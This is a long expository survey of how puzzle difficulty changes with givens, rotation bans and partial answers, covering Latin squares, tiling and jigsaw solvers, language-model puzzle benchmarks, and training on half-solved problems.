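Both proofs of impossibility give each row, column and diagonal a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weights of the four lines through any unattacked square add up to at least 1. Each new queen therefore occupies lines with a total weight of at least 1, and no two queens can share a line, so the missing queens cannot all fit if there are more of them than the total weight of all the lines. In Nielsen's construction, 0.784n queens are missing and the weights add up to slightly less than that.

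These blocking arrangements are carefully designed, and random ones cause far less trouble. In Gomes's experiments, which included boards with 2,000 rows, larger boards could hold a larger share of their queens placed at random before completion became impossible. Gent and colleagues found one random board, with 108 rows and 30 queens missing, that took a simple backtracking program 6.6 trillion steps and almost two days, but very few of the random boards were difficult for a more sophisticated solver. Most sets of given queens may therefore be easy to complete, even though the problem is NP-complete.

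### Why the number of Sudoku givens is a weak guide

The number of givens in a Sudoku does not show how much they reveal. Here are two four-by-four versions, in which each row, column and two-by-two box must contain the digits 1 to 4:

```
1 2 . .        . . 3 4
. 4 . .        3 4 1 2
. . . 3        . . 4 3
. . 2 .        4 3 2 1
```

The grid on the left has five givens and a single solution, which the solver can reach without guessing. The top-left box lacks only a 3, which goes in the second row. The first column then must have 4 at the bottom and 2 above it, and the rest follows in the same way. The grid on the right has twelve givens but two solutions. The four empty cells can hold 1, 2 in the top row and 2, 1 in the third, or the other way round.

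A published Sudoku normally has only one solution, but the number of givens can still be a poor measure of its difficulty. Adding the 3 to the second row of the left-hand grid would raise the number of givens from five to six and save the solver only one easy step. Adding a digit that is harder to deduce would also bring the total to six, but it could save a long search.

Sudoku has the same row and column rules as a Latin square, so the arrangement of its empty cells probably matters for the same reasons. When the empty cells are spread evenly over rows, columns and boxes, a solver has fewer places to start than when some rows are nearly full, even with the same number of givens.

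### When a given helps

A puzzle-maker can guarantee that a puzzle has a solution by taking all the givens from the same finished answer. Checking that the givens don't break any rules is not enough, as the two queens on the seven-by-seven board show. Checking that a completion exists can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

How much a correct piece of the answer helps depends on what the solver can work out from it. Kautz and colleagues wrote the same Latin square puzzles as logical formulas in two ways. The basic version required each cell to have a symbol and no symbol to repeat in a row or column. The fuller version also included consequences of these rules, such as that every symbol must appear in each row. Near the point where the basic version became hard, each choice in the fuller version settled about five times as many other values as in the basic one.

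With the fuller version, Satz solved all the grids of order 28 with at most one backtrack. With the basic version, it needed more than 100,000 backtracks on grids with many holes. The effort did not fall again as the number of holes grew, so extra givens generally did make the puzzle easier with the basic version.

If a puzzle has many solutions, even a correct given that settles many other cells can make it harder, because the given rules out every solution that does not contain it, possibly including the ones that were easiest to find. *Counting-Based Search* (Pesant, Quimper and Zanarini, 2012) measures a related effect with solution density, the share of a single constraint's solutions in which a variable has a particular value. Its program tries values with a high density first, to rule out as few solutions as possible. In tests on eight kinds of problem, the program generally did better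 than other general-purpose methods.

A given fixes a choice before the search begins, so its effect depends on how many solutions it leaves. On an empty Latin square, each symbol appears in a given cell in the same number of solutions, because swapping two symbols turns the solutions with one symbol in that cell into the solutions with the other. The first given therefore does no harm. Chessboard squares are not interchangeable in this way. The four-by-four queens puzzle has two solutions, and neither has a queen in a corner, so a given queen in a corner makes the puzzle impossible.

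If a puzzle has only one solution, a correct given cannot rule out an easier one. A solver could ignore the given and still reach the same answer, so it cannot make the puzzle inherently harder, although it may slow a particular program down. Almost all the commercial cubes described earlier have only one solution, so this applies to placing some of their pieces correctly in advance.

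## What changes when pieces may no longer be turned or flipped?

A given fixes both the position and the orientation of one piece, while a ban on turning fixes the orientation of every piece but no positions. If the puzzle-maker marks the right way up on all four tiles of the two-by-two board without placing any, the number of candidates falls from 6,144 to 24. The search program described earlier then needs 25 placements to search them, instead of 604.

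A ban on turning always removes candidates. Whether it also makes a type of puzzle easy at every size depends on the board.

### Tiles in a single row

Ebbesen and colleagues studied a row of square tiles with coloured sides. Touching sides must have the same colour, and a side that faces the border can have any colour. They asked how the difficulty changes when the solver may swap tiles, turn them, or do both.

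If the tiles in a row can swap places but not turn, their top and bottom colours don't matter. Each tile is a link between its left colour and its right colour, and a finished row is a path that uses every link exactly once, called an Eulerian trail. A program can tell whether one exists by counting.

One of their examples has four tiles, with left and right colours 1-2 on one, 1-3 on another, and 3-4 on the other two. In this version the solver may also flip a tile, which swaps its left and right colours. Touching sides must match, so colours inside the row come in pairs, and a colour that appears an odd number of times must be at one end. Colour 2 appears once, colour 3 three times, and the others twice each. The row must therefore have 2 at one end and 3 at the other, and the trail 2, 1, 3, 4, 3 solves it. The solver doesn't need to try all 4! × 2⁴ = 384 layouts, because a solution exists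 whenever the tiles link the colours into one connected network and at most two colours appear an odd number of times.

Without flips, the links become one-way, and each colour must appear on left sides as often as on right sides, except at the ends of the row. Suppose the tiles read 2–1, 3–1, 3–4 and 4–3 from left to right. Colour 1 is on the right of two tiles and on the left of none, so no order works. These tiles can be ordered only with a flip, but a program can find this out just as quickly as when flips are allowed.

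If tiles can turn but not swap places, the program works along the row from the left. It keeps a list of the colours that could be on the right side of the latest tile. The list never has more than four entries, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of tiles.

If the solver can both swap and turn tiles, the problem is NP-complete. A quarter turn brings a tile's top and bottom colours into the row, so each tile offers two possible links. Counting works only after the solver has chosen one link for every tile, and with M tiles there are 2ᴹ ways to choose.

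Ebbesen and colleagues proved that this choice can be hard by translating a logic problem into tiles. The problem is to assign true or false to variables so that exactly one of the three variables in each clause is true. Rotating a tile so that a colour faces the border hides that colour. If a colour occurs on only two tiles, both must show it or both must hide it, so one tile's rotation constrains the other's. Each clause also has a tile with the same colour on all four sides. This tile needs two neighbours that show its colour, and only three other tiles have that colour. The two that show it stand for the false variables, and the third stands for the true one.

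This proof uses more colours as the puzzle grows. For any fixed number of colours, the problem is easy in theory, because Ebbesen and colleagues give a method whose running time grows as M + 5^(K⁴) for M tiles and K colours. But with three colours the second term is already 5⁸¹, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶, so the guarantee has little practical use beyond two colours, for which they have a simpler method.

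Adding a second row makes the puzzle NP-complete even if no tile can turn. The proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Each number becomes a bar of tiles, held together by a colour that no other bar has. The colours of the top row force its layout and divide the bottom row into gaps of equal length, each with room for exactly three bars. Filling the board therefore divides the numbers into the required groups.

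| What the solver may do | One row | Larger boards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap tiles | Fast | NP-complete from two rows up |
| Turn tiles in place | Fast | NP-complete in general |
| Swap and turn tiles | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Ebbesen and colleagues credit the result for pieces that turn in place on larger boards to Goles and Rapaport. This result requires boards that grow in both directions. On a board with only two rows, a program can still work through the columns from left to right, because the two pieces in each column can be turned in only 4² = 16 ways.

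Banning turns therefore makes a single row easy instead of NP-complete, but it does not necessarily make a board easy. A particular board may still become much easier, as the four-tile puzzle does.

### Rectangles that may turn

Rectangle packing is the problem of finding the smallest box that holds a set of rectangles without overlap. Huang and Korf (2014), in *Optimal Rectangle Packing*, note that allowing two orientations for each of N rectangles makes the search space for a given box 2ᴺ times as large. Their running times are only loosely related to this factor.

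The program took 22 seconds with 18 rectangles that could not turn and more than two days with 18 that could. Turning explains only part of the gap, because the rectangles that could turn were also up to 35 units long instead of 18, and the program had to test 35 boxes instead of 12.

In another pair of sets, however, the program was faster when the rectangles could turn. It took 17 seconds to pack 22 rectangles that could turn, with sizes 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and so on up to 22 × 23, but more than nine hours to pack 22 rectangles of equal perimeter that could not. Allowing turns made the first search space about four million times larger, but the rectangles in that set share side lengths and line up into larger blocks with almost no wasted space. When so little space can be wasted, the program can abandon a partial packing as soon as it leaves a gap that no rectangle fills.

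Allowing pieces to turn adds arrangements to search, but it can also add good solutions. Huang and Korf packed the same twelve rectangles, from 1 × 12 and 2 × 11 to 12 × 1, with and without turning. The smallest box is 13 × 29 (area 377) if the rectangles cannot turn and 14 × 26 (area 364) if they can, and 364 is exactly their combined area. Turning also makes the 1 × 12 and 12 × 1 rectangles interchangeable, and likewise the others, so the set becomes six identical pairs. Huang and Korf observe that sets with duplicates are quick to solve.

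### Turning the whole puzzle

The four correct answers to the four-tile puzzle are rotations of one board, so only one remains when each tile's orientation is fixed. Banning turns therefore divides the number of candidates by 256 and the number of correct answers by 4, which makes a random guess 64 times as likely to be right. For N tiles on a square board with a single solution, apart from rotated copies, the ban divides the candidates by 4ᴺ and the correct answers by 4, so a random guess is 4ᴺ⁻¹ times as likely to be right.

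Rectangle packing has a similar symmetry. If every rectangle can turn, rotating a packing of a tall box by 90 degrees gives a packing of a wide one, so Huang and Korf's program tests only boxes that are at least as high as they are wide. If the rectangles cannot turn, skipping the wide boxes is safe only for special sets, such as those in which every w × h rectangle has an h × w partner.

Removing copies saves a systematic program work because dead ends have copies too, though it does not help a random guesser. On the four-tile board, P, R and S can fit together and leave a corner that Q cannot fill. This hole can be in any of the four corners, and a program without a symmetry-breaking condition has to rule out each case separately. Requiring P to be in the top-left corner leaves only one case. A program that stops at its first answer usually saves less, because with the copies included it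 can stop at any of four answers. The saving matters most when the program has to prove that a puzzle has no solution.

Eternity II, a commercial puzzle released in 2007, combines symmetry breaking with real hints. It has 256 square tiles for a 16 × 16 board. The publisher offered $2 million for the first complete solution, but nobody had claimed the prize when the competition closed at the end of 2010. In *MILP and Max-Clique based heuristics for the Eternity II puzzle*, Salassa, Vancroonenburg and colleagues (2017) used one yes-or-no variable for each combination of tile, row, column and rotation. Rotation multiplies the number of variables by only four, yet their exact methods solved boards no larger than 6 × 6.

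The rules of Eternity II fix one starter tile near the middle of the board, in a stated rotation. Without that rule, this interior tile could go in any of 14 × 14 = 196 cells in four rotations, so fixing it cuts the candidates by a factor of 784. If the puzzle has only one solution apart from rotated copies, a factor of 4 is symmetry breaking and the remaining factor of 196 is information about the solution. Smaller clue puzzles, sold separately, revealed the placement of up to four more tiles. All four together cut the candidates by a further factor of about 360 billion, none of it from symmetry, because fixing the starter has already removed the rotated copies. About 10⁵⁴⁵ candidates still remain, even with the border tiles confined to the border.

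Eternity II may have other solutions, some of which the starter and the clues could rule out. Martinsson (2017), in *A Linear Threshold for Uniqueness of Solutions to Random Jigsaw Puzzles*, studied when large random puzzles have more than one solution. The puzzles have n × n tiles that can turn, and the colour of each seam is chosen at random. With at most 2n/√e colours, or about 1.21n, there are almost certainly at least two different solutions. If the number of colours exceeds 2n by any fixed percentage, all solutions are almost certainly the same apart from turning the board, swapping identical tiles, or turning tiles that look the same after a half turn. If the number of colours grows faster than n, the only solutions are the four rotations of the same board.

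For n = 16, the two limits are 19.4 and 32. Eternity II has 22 colours, which is in the range the theorem leaves open. It also has a marked border, unlike Martinsson's puzzles, and 16 may be too small for a result about very large boards to apply.

Martinsson explains the lower limit with an estimate for tiles coloured independently. There are 4^(n²) × (n²)! ways to lay them out, and each of the 2n(n − 1) seams matches with probability 1/q. The expected number of solutions is therefore

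4^(n²) × (n²)! / q^(2n(n−1)),

which for large n switches from huge to tiny at about 1.21n colours. If the tiles cannot turn, the factor 4^(n²) disappears, and the same estimate puts the switch at half as many colours, about 0.61n. Between these two values, a large random puzzle should have many solutions when its tiles can turn and only the original one when they cannot. In this range, a ban on turning removes correct answers along with wrong ones, so the odds of a random guess improve by less than the fall in candidates suggests.

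### Jigsaws with a picture

Computer-vision researchers classify jigsaws with square pieces by what the solver must work out about each piece. *Jigsaw Puzzles with Pieces of Unknown Orientation* (Gallagher, 2012) presents a method that assembles a picture whether or not the orientations are known. Gallagher also treated puzzles in which every piece is in its place but may be turned the wrong way. *A Generalized Genetic Algorithm-Based Solver for Very Large Jigsaw Puzzles* (2017) lists these cases as numbered types and adds one for two-sided pieces, which have a different picture on each face.

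| Type | What the solver must find | Candidates for n pieces | With nine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | n! | 362,880 |
| 2 | Position and rotation | n! × 4ⁿ | 95 billion |
| 3 | Rotation | 4ⁿ | 262,144 |
| 4 | Position, rotation and side | n! × 8ⁿ | 49 trillion |

A Type 2 puzzle has the same whole-board symmetry as the four tiles. *Multi-Phase Relaxation Labeling for Square Jigsaw Puzzle Solving* (2023) handles this by fixing one piece at a random rotation, as an "angular anchor" for the rest of the picture. This works on a square board because each of the four possible rotations leads to one copy of the solution. On a rectangular board, the chosen rotation may turn the picture sideways relative to the frame, so that it doesn't fit.

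Two pieces that fit together still fit if both turn together, so comparing pieces cannot show which way up the whole picture belongs. *JigSync* (Pahari, Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) proved this for a common kind of solver, which measures how pairs of pieces lie relative to each other and then looks for the layout that best agrees with the measurements. Turning all the measurements by the same angle turns the best layout with them and leaves every error unchanged. If a program tries all four orientations and keeps the one with the smallest error, its choice therefore depends only on rounding error.

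The picture on a single piece can reveal its correct orientation, since sky is usually above ground and faces are usually upright. Pahari and colleagues trained a network to estimate a piece's rotation from its content alone, and it was right 93.6% of the time on nine-piece puzzles. Replacing the comparison of errors with this estimate raised the share of pieces in the correct cell from 16.6% to 36.7%, in a test that specified which pieces were neighbours.

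Unknown rotation makes the search space for nine pieces 262,144 times as large, but the network would get all nine rotations right more than half the time if its errors were independent. A plain coloured tile, unlike a piece of a photograph, has no cue to its correct rotation. Forbidding rotation may therefore save a solver much more work on coloured tiles than on photographs.

### Fit and rotation in tests of language models

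*PuzzleMate* (Dasgupta, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tests fit and rotation separately, using photographs taken from the solver's point of view of 48-piece jigsaws of comic-book heroes. Each question has a yes-or-no answer. In one task, the model sees a gap and a correctly rotated piece and decides whether the piece belongs there. In another, the piece does belong in the gap, and the model decides whether it is the right way round. The table gives accuracy on images from the better of two cameras.

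| Model | Does the piece fit? (%) | Is it the right way round? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 90 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 58 | 93 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54 | 50 |

Judging rotation looks much easier than judging fit, but the larger LLaVA model's results are a reason for caution. This small 2023 model did little better than chance on fit, yet it matched GPT-5.2 on rotation. The rotation task probably has a cue that models can use without carefully comparing the piece with the gap, and the picture on the piece is an obvious candidate.

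Checking a rotation is also easier than finding one. If a model checks each of four rotations with 93% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only about 75% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues don't test whether a model can judge fit when the piece's rotation is unknown, so their scores don't show how much harder free orientation makes the task.

*PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) is a benchmark that requires the solver to handle fit and rotation together. It shows a model a solid made of cubes and four pairs of smaller solids, and asks which pair can form the large one. Each smaller solid can be rotated into any of 24 orientations. In tests run in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 50.0% correctly, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 27.5%. Random guessing would score 25%.

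These scores are low partly because Patel selected for difficulty, keeping 100 of the original 168 problems that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had answered wrongly, plus the 20 correctly answered ones that had taken it longest. Scores also varied widely between kinds of shape, although the rules for turning stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.0% on solids cut from a block and 34.4% on rectangular loops. Patel suggests that a block makes some wrong options easy to reject, because a part is missing a corner or is too long.

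Some wrong options in *PolyComp* contain the mirror image of a correct part. A solver that overlooks the ban on mirror images will accept them, so the ban makes the problem harder. In the cube puzzle, which didn't offer forbidden pieces as answers, ruling out flips only removed candidates.

Other benchmarks keep the rule on turning constant. *TangramPuzzle* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) has models assemble seven flat shapes into an outline, and the shapes can always turn. *JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses interlocking jigsaw pieces that are always upright, because turning could give a puzzle more than one solution. On its 16-piece puzzles, GPT-5.5 put 69.65% of the pieces in the right place, and the other general-purpose models scored between 6.6% and 12%, against 6.25% for random guessing. Most of the models therefore misplaced most pieces even when they knew every piece's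 orientation.

Keeping the pieces upright also narrows down where the border pieces can go. A piece with flat sides at the top and left, for example, can only be the top-left corner. If a solver uses the flat sides, a 16-piece puzzle has (2!)⁴ × 4! = 384 possible arrangements. If the pieces could turn, any corner piece could go in any corner and any side piece on any side, and there would be 4! × 8! × 4! × 4⁴, or about 5.9 billion. Models seem to use this information. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their puzzles, it placed 34% of the corner pieces correctly in 144-piece puzzles but only 1% of the interior ones.

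No published test of language models appears to switch rotation on and off while keeping everything else the same. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), a method for training models on puzzles, has a setting for the number of angles by which an image may be turned, but its experiments always use four. Pahari and colleagues released a set of jigsaws with a separate setting for rotation, but they built it for programs trained to solve jigsaws. The closest to a direct test comes from Jiang and colleagues, who gave DeepSeek-R1 cube puzzles with and without flips. Even without flips, the pieces could still lie in any of four rotations.

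## What happens when a model is given part of the answer?

The easy cube puzzles supply part of the answer by starting with some pieces in place. In other tests, the model fills gaps in a plan, says whether a half-finished puzzle can still be solved, or solves a crossword clue with a few letters of the answer filled in. Researchers also supply partial answers during training, so that a model sometimes succeeds on problems it can't solve alone.

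### Judging a plan and filling its gaps

M-PORTAL, MARBLE's task based on Portal 2, uses levels in which the player crosses rooms by opening pairs of linked portals. An experienced player chose 16 fan-made levels, took screenshots, and wrote a correct plan for each, sometimes with dozens of steps. The player also wrote wrong versions of five steps per level.

In one half of M-PORTAL, the model is given a complete plan and has to classify it as correct or incorrect. Each of the five steps appears in either a correct or an incorrect version, which gives 2⁵ = 32 plans per level, only one of them correct. A model that rejected every plan would be right 97% of the time, so Jiang and colleagues report an F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is the average (harmonic mean) of the share of accepted plans that are correct and the share of correct plans that are accepted. Accepting every plan gives an F1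 of 6.1%, which is also the published chance baseline. The twelve models scored between 0% and 7.6%.

In the other half, the plan has five blanks, and the model fills them in order from ten options, five right and five wrong. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways to do this, so a random guess is right about 0.003% of the time. The best model, o3, got 17.6% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 16.1%.

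Choosing from a list of options is a different task from writing the missing steps. The right and wrong versions of a step are very similar, so a model can pair them up and compare them. The blanks also show where the mistakes could be. A model that worked out the order of the steps from the rest of the plan, but could not tell right versions from wrong ones, would still succeed once in 2⁵ = 32 tries (3.1%), almost a thousand times the published baseline.

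Only five models scored above 5%, and two of them were text-only releases of DeepSeek-R1, which received no images of the level. The newer release scored 8.4%, the third-best result. Some of the right answers must therefore come from checking which steps fit together based on their wording, without any knowledge of the room.

A rough calculation shows how much the options helped o3. A model could judge plans by picking one version of each of the five steps and accepting only the plan that matches all five picks. It would accept one plan per level, so its F1 score would equal the share of levels on which all its picks are right. If o3 had judged plans this way, as well as it filled blanks, its F1 would have been 17.6%, but its actual F1 was 6.6%. It also wrote much less when judging plans, about 800 tokens on average compared with 3,600 for the blanks.

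Jiang and colleagues varied the number of blanks for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, always offering twice as many options as blanks. The model was correct about 70% of the time with one blank, where guessing would score 50%, but less than 1% of the time with four or more. A model that chose the correct version of each step 70% of the time but ordered the steps randomly would score 0.7⁴ / 4!, or 1%, with four blanks and about 0.1% with five. Ordering the steps may therefore have been a bigger problem for Qwen than choosing the correct version of each one.

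### Recognising a dead end

A solver who is partway through a puzzle needs to know whether the current position can still lead to a solution, and what to do next. In *FINEREASON*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested these two skills separately on Sudoku, logic grids, graph colouring (where linked points must have different colours) and the Game of 24 (where four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to make 24). A search program worked through each puzzle one move at a time, so the researchers knew which positions were dead ends.

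In the first test, the model classifies a position as solvable or unsolvable, and guessing gives 50%. In the second, the prompt states whether the position is solvable, and the model gives the next move. The right move is an untried step forward if the position is solvable and a single step back if it is a dead end. Because the prompt identifies dead ends, a wrong move can't be due to failing to recognise one. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model overall, alongside its score on whole puzzles.

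| Puzzle | Whole puzzle solved (%) | Solvable or not (%) | Next move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0 | 81.0 | 70.2 |
| Graph colouring | 78.4 | 94.6 | 65.0 |
| Game of 24 | 54.1 | 97.4 | 86.6 |
| Logic grids | 45.7 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Neither o1 nor GPT-4o solved any whole Sudokus, but o1 did far better on single steps, where GPT-4o got 52.4% on solvability and 38.8% on the next move. Solving a whole Sudoku takes many correct steps in a row, so even small error rates compound. If o1 had to make both decisions correctly at each step, it would succeed on about 57% of steps (0.81 × 0.702) and get through ten steps without an error less than 1% of the time.

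This calculation treats solving a puzzle as a chain of the tested steps, which does not always fit the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 83.7% of whole Game of 24 puzzles but found the right next move only 54.6% of the time, and o1 did better on whole graph colourings than on single moves. The move test has strict rules that a model solving the whole puzzle can ignore. A model fails if it goes back two steps instead of one, or if it steps back and immediately tries another digit. Chen and colleagues found that the first mistake, going back to the wrong position, was the most common Sudoku error for every model. The second was the next most common for o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, even though it is a sensible way to continue.

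Dead ends in Sudoku were also hard to recognise. GPT-4o identified only 6.4% of them, because it called almost every position solvable, while o1 identified 73.2%. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o identified 95.6% of dead ends. That puzzle takes only three operations, so a solver can check most continuations, whereas a wrong digit in a Sudoku may cause no visible conflict for many moves. Models also misjudged solvability more often when more cells were empty.

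A solver can show that a position is solvable by finding one continuation that works, but showing that it is a dead end requires ruling out every continuation, either one by one or with a single argument that covers them all. A yes-or-no answer does not show whether the model did either, so high accuracy on solvability does not imply that it could finish the puzzle.

### Formulas of the same length

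With 2-SAT problems, researchers can change how much a solver can deduce without making the puzzle longer. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a is true or b is false", and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that every clause holds. Unlike 3-SAT, 2-SAT can be solved quickly with well-known methods. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) wrote these formulas as everyday sentences, for example about which people are on the red or blue team. The model had to say whether a solution exists and, if so, give one.

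In one type of formula, some variables are free, and each of the others is linked to a free variable, which means it must equal that variable or its opposite. Any choice for the free variables works, so the model doesn't need to search and only has to follow each link correctly. With 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a valid solution only 8.3% of the time. Each link takes two clauses, so there are 25 links, and an error rate of about 10% per link would explain this score. The model correctly said every time that a solution exists.

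Another type of formula has a planted backbone. For some variables, a pair of clauses such as "x or y" and "x or not y" forces x to be true in every solution. These forced values resemble givens, except that the solver has to infer them from the clauses. GPT-OSS-120B gave a valid solution for 98.3% of formulas of this type with 50 clauses, so formulas of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

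A third type joins two groups of variables. Setting every variable in the first group to true satisfies all of that group's clauses, and setting every variable in the second group to false satisfies all of the second group's clauses. A single bridging clause rules out this obvious answer. Es-sebbani and colleagues moved the bridging clause to different positions in the list to see whether models failed to revise their earlier choices when it appeared late.

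They tested four models, varying these features while keeping the number of clauses fixed. To test whether models detect repetition, they also joined a 50-clause formula to a copy of itself with new names.

| Change | Effect on valid answers |
|---|---|
| More free variables (20 clauses) | Much harder |
| Larger backbone (75 clauses) | About 10% lower from no backbone to a full one |
| Bridging clause later in the list (75 clauses) | No significant effect |
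| Renamed copy instead of 50 new clauses (100 clauses) | No significant difference |

Free variables affect the models' performance even though they don't change the odds of guessing correctly. A problem with 20 clauses always has ten tied variables, so a random assignment has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1,024) chance of being correct, however many variables are free. Adding free variables increases the number of solutions and candidate assignments in equal proportion. However, each choice then settles fewer other variables, and the models seem to rely on settling many at once. The prompt's wording also changes slightly, because it mentions more people or objects. The effect was clear at 20 clauses but not statistically significant when Es-sebbani and colleagues pooled all sizes.

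The position of the bridge probably made no difference because models often restate the clauses as an unordered set before solving them. The copied formula was harder than the original 50 clauses alone, although a solver who noticed the copy could reuse the first answer with the names changed. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition, and they did the work twice, as a program without symmetry breaking would.

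### Boards that are partly filled

By October 2026, the strongest models could complete some partly filled pentomino boards without error. *Write Once, Plan Many* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a 6 × 10 board and the twelve pentominoes, the shapes made by joining five squares edge to edge. Some pieces are already placed and can't move. The model is given a picture of the board and must place the remaining pieces, which it can turn or flip, so that they fill every empty cell.

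Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each solved all 20 test boards. Yang and colleagues also distorted the boards in two ways, slanting them or bending them into rings, without changing the puzzle.

| Model | Plain picture (%) | Slanted (%) | Bent into rings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 100 |

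The fixed pieces help as much on a distorted board as on a plain one if the model can read them. For Terra, the distorted picture cancelled most of the benefit. The experiment can't show how large that benefit was, because Yang and colleagues did not vary the number of fixed pieces. A model with a perfect score on the plain boards might also have solved boards with fewer fixed pieces. Twenty successes out of twenty are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

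Givens can carry information about the rules as well as the answer. Gangloff and Hůla tested this with a small non-language neural network of about a million parameters. It completed 6 × 6 Latin squares that had at least 14 blank cells and also obeyed two to four extra rules, such as allowing only odd numbers on a diagonal. Along with the puzzle, one version of the network received a coded description of the extra rules, and another received two solved grids that obeyed them. A third received only the puzzle.

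On new puzzles with familiar sets of rules, the network given only the puzzle still completed 60.5% of the grids perfectly. It had learned the row and column rules, which never changed, and it could infer something about the other rules from the given cells. With the solved examples, the score rose to 95.2%, and with the description, it rose to 99.2%.

Extra information did not always help. When a puzzle used a new rule whose parts had never appeared together in training, the network with the description scored 34.6%, compared with 52.1% for the network without it. The solved examples still helped, giving 65.0%. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always receives a description never learns to infer rules from the grid. Hiding the description in half of the training puzzles raised the score from 34.6% to 58.8%, which supports this explanation.

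### Lengths and letters in a crossword

A crossword clue often has several reasonable answers, so a hint can raise a model's score by indicating which one the puzzle-maker wants. In *CulturalCrosswords*, Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 53 crosswords in 42 languages, made from riddles about local culture. They gave eleven models the same clues with different amounts of help. One version had only the clues, another added the length of each answer, and a third also revealed about a quarter of its letters. A further version gave the lengths and the crossword grid, which shows where answers cross.

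For 962 clues, the researchers had a list of other answers that human reviewers had accepted, so they could score each response twice, once against the puzzle's own answer and once also accepting the listed alternatives. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Help added | Puzzle's own answer only | Alternatives also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths | +22.8 | +8.4 |
| Letters, on top of lengths | +9.6 | +8.4 |
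| Crossword grid, on top of lengths | +4.6 | +3.0 |

Most of the apparent benefit of giving the answer's length disappears when alternative answers also count as correct. For example, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from "Coca-Cola" to "Coke" when given the length. It had already understood the clue and needed the length only to choose between the two names. Lengths alone rule out 91.7% of the listed alternatives. The remaining gain of 8.4 points may also include some changes of wording, because the list of alternatives is incomplete.

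Supplying letters raised both scores by similar amounts. The lengths had already excluded most alternatives, so the letters probably helped models find answers they had missed. The letters also give away part of the answer directly, whereas in the grid a crossing letter helps only if the model has solved the other clue correctly.

Seeing the grid made the answers fit together better. The share of all crossings where the two answers agreed rose from 61.8% to 71.5%, but the share of all clues where the answer matched the puzzle's own rose by only 2.8 points. Two wrong answers can share a letter, so some of the improvement was in consistency and not accuracy.

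Saxton-Knight and colleagues also asked for a completed grid instead of a list of answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 75.6% to 5.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5's barely changed, from 82.6% to 80.4%. The instructions for the two tasks also differed in other ways, so the difficulty of placing letters may not explain Gemini's whole drop. But Gemini gave most of the right answers when it could list them, which a test that accepted only completed grids would not have shown.

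### Training on half-solved problems

Reinforcement learning improves a model's mathematics by letting it attempt each problem several times and making the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in a standard training set.

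Models given the beginning of a solution can often finish an answer that they would rarely have started correctly. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that the average score on hard problems rose from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the longest excerpt from the solution. Even then, the models missed about a fifth of the possible score, so they did not always make good use of the excerpt.

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains the advantage with a calculation. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If it is given the first half, it succeeds once in 100, so the number of attempts needed falls to roughly its square root.

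In one study, researchers took some of the hardest problems from a large collection and put the first 50% of a written solution in the prompt during training. After 100 training steps, they cut this to 25%. The final tests contained no hints, yet the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Before this training, the model failed six of the 30 competition problems in all 32 attempts, and this fell to three afterward.

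The starting score was measured before this extra training, so hints do not explain the whole gain. When Li and colleagues trained the model on hard problems without hints, it also improved, but much more slowly. Keeping the hints at 50% throughout gave a score of 59.4%. Adding a last stage without hints did not raise the score further, which suggests that the model had already learned to start without them.

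The most useful part of a solution to reveal is sometimes the beginning and sometimes a later step. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks for all possible values of f(1000), where f is an unknown function on the positive whole numbers. The hint reveals that applying f twice gives back the original number, that f leaves odd numbers unchanged, and that it either leaves even numbers unchanged or swaps them in pairs. Working out these facts is most of the difficulty. In other solutions, the opening is routine and the key idea comes later. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) therefore argues against always revealing the beginning, and reports experiments in which hints taken from the beginning missed important steps.

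It is less obvious why practice at finishing solutions should help a model start them. Li and colleagues do not train the model to write the hints. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses openings of many lengths, does not either, and it also finds improvement on the original problems. Qu and colleagues suggest that models often revisit the supplied steps while reasoning. This would give the models practice at reasoning from points they could also reach without help, and what they learn there would carry over to the original problem.

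Practice at recognising dead ends can also help a model with other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on an equal mix of mathematics problems and partial puzzle positions. It scored 87.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 82.3% after the same amount of training on mathematics alone. With a smaller model, a larger share of unsolvable positions gave better results.

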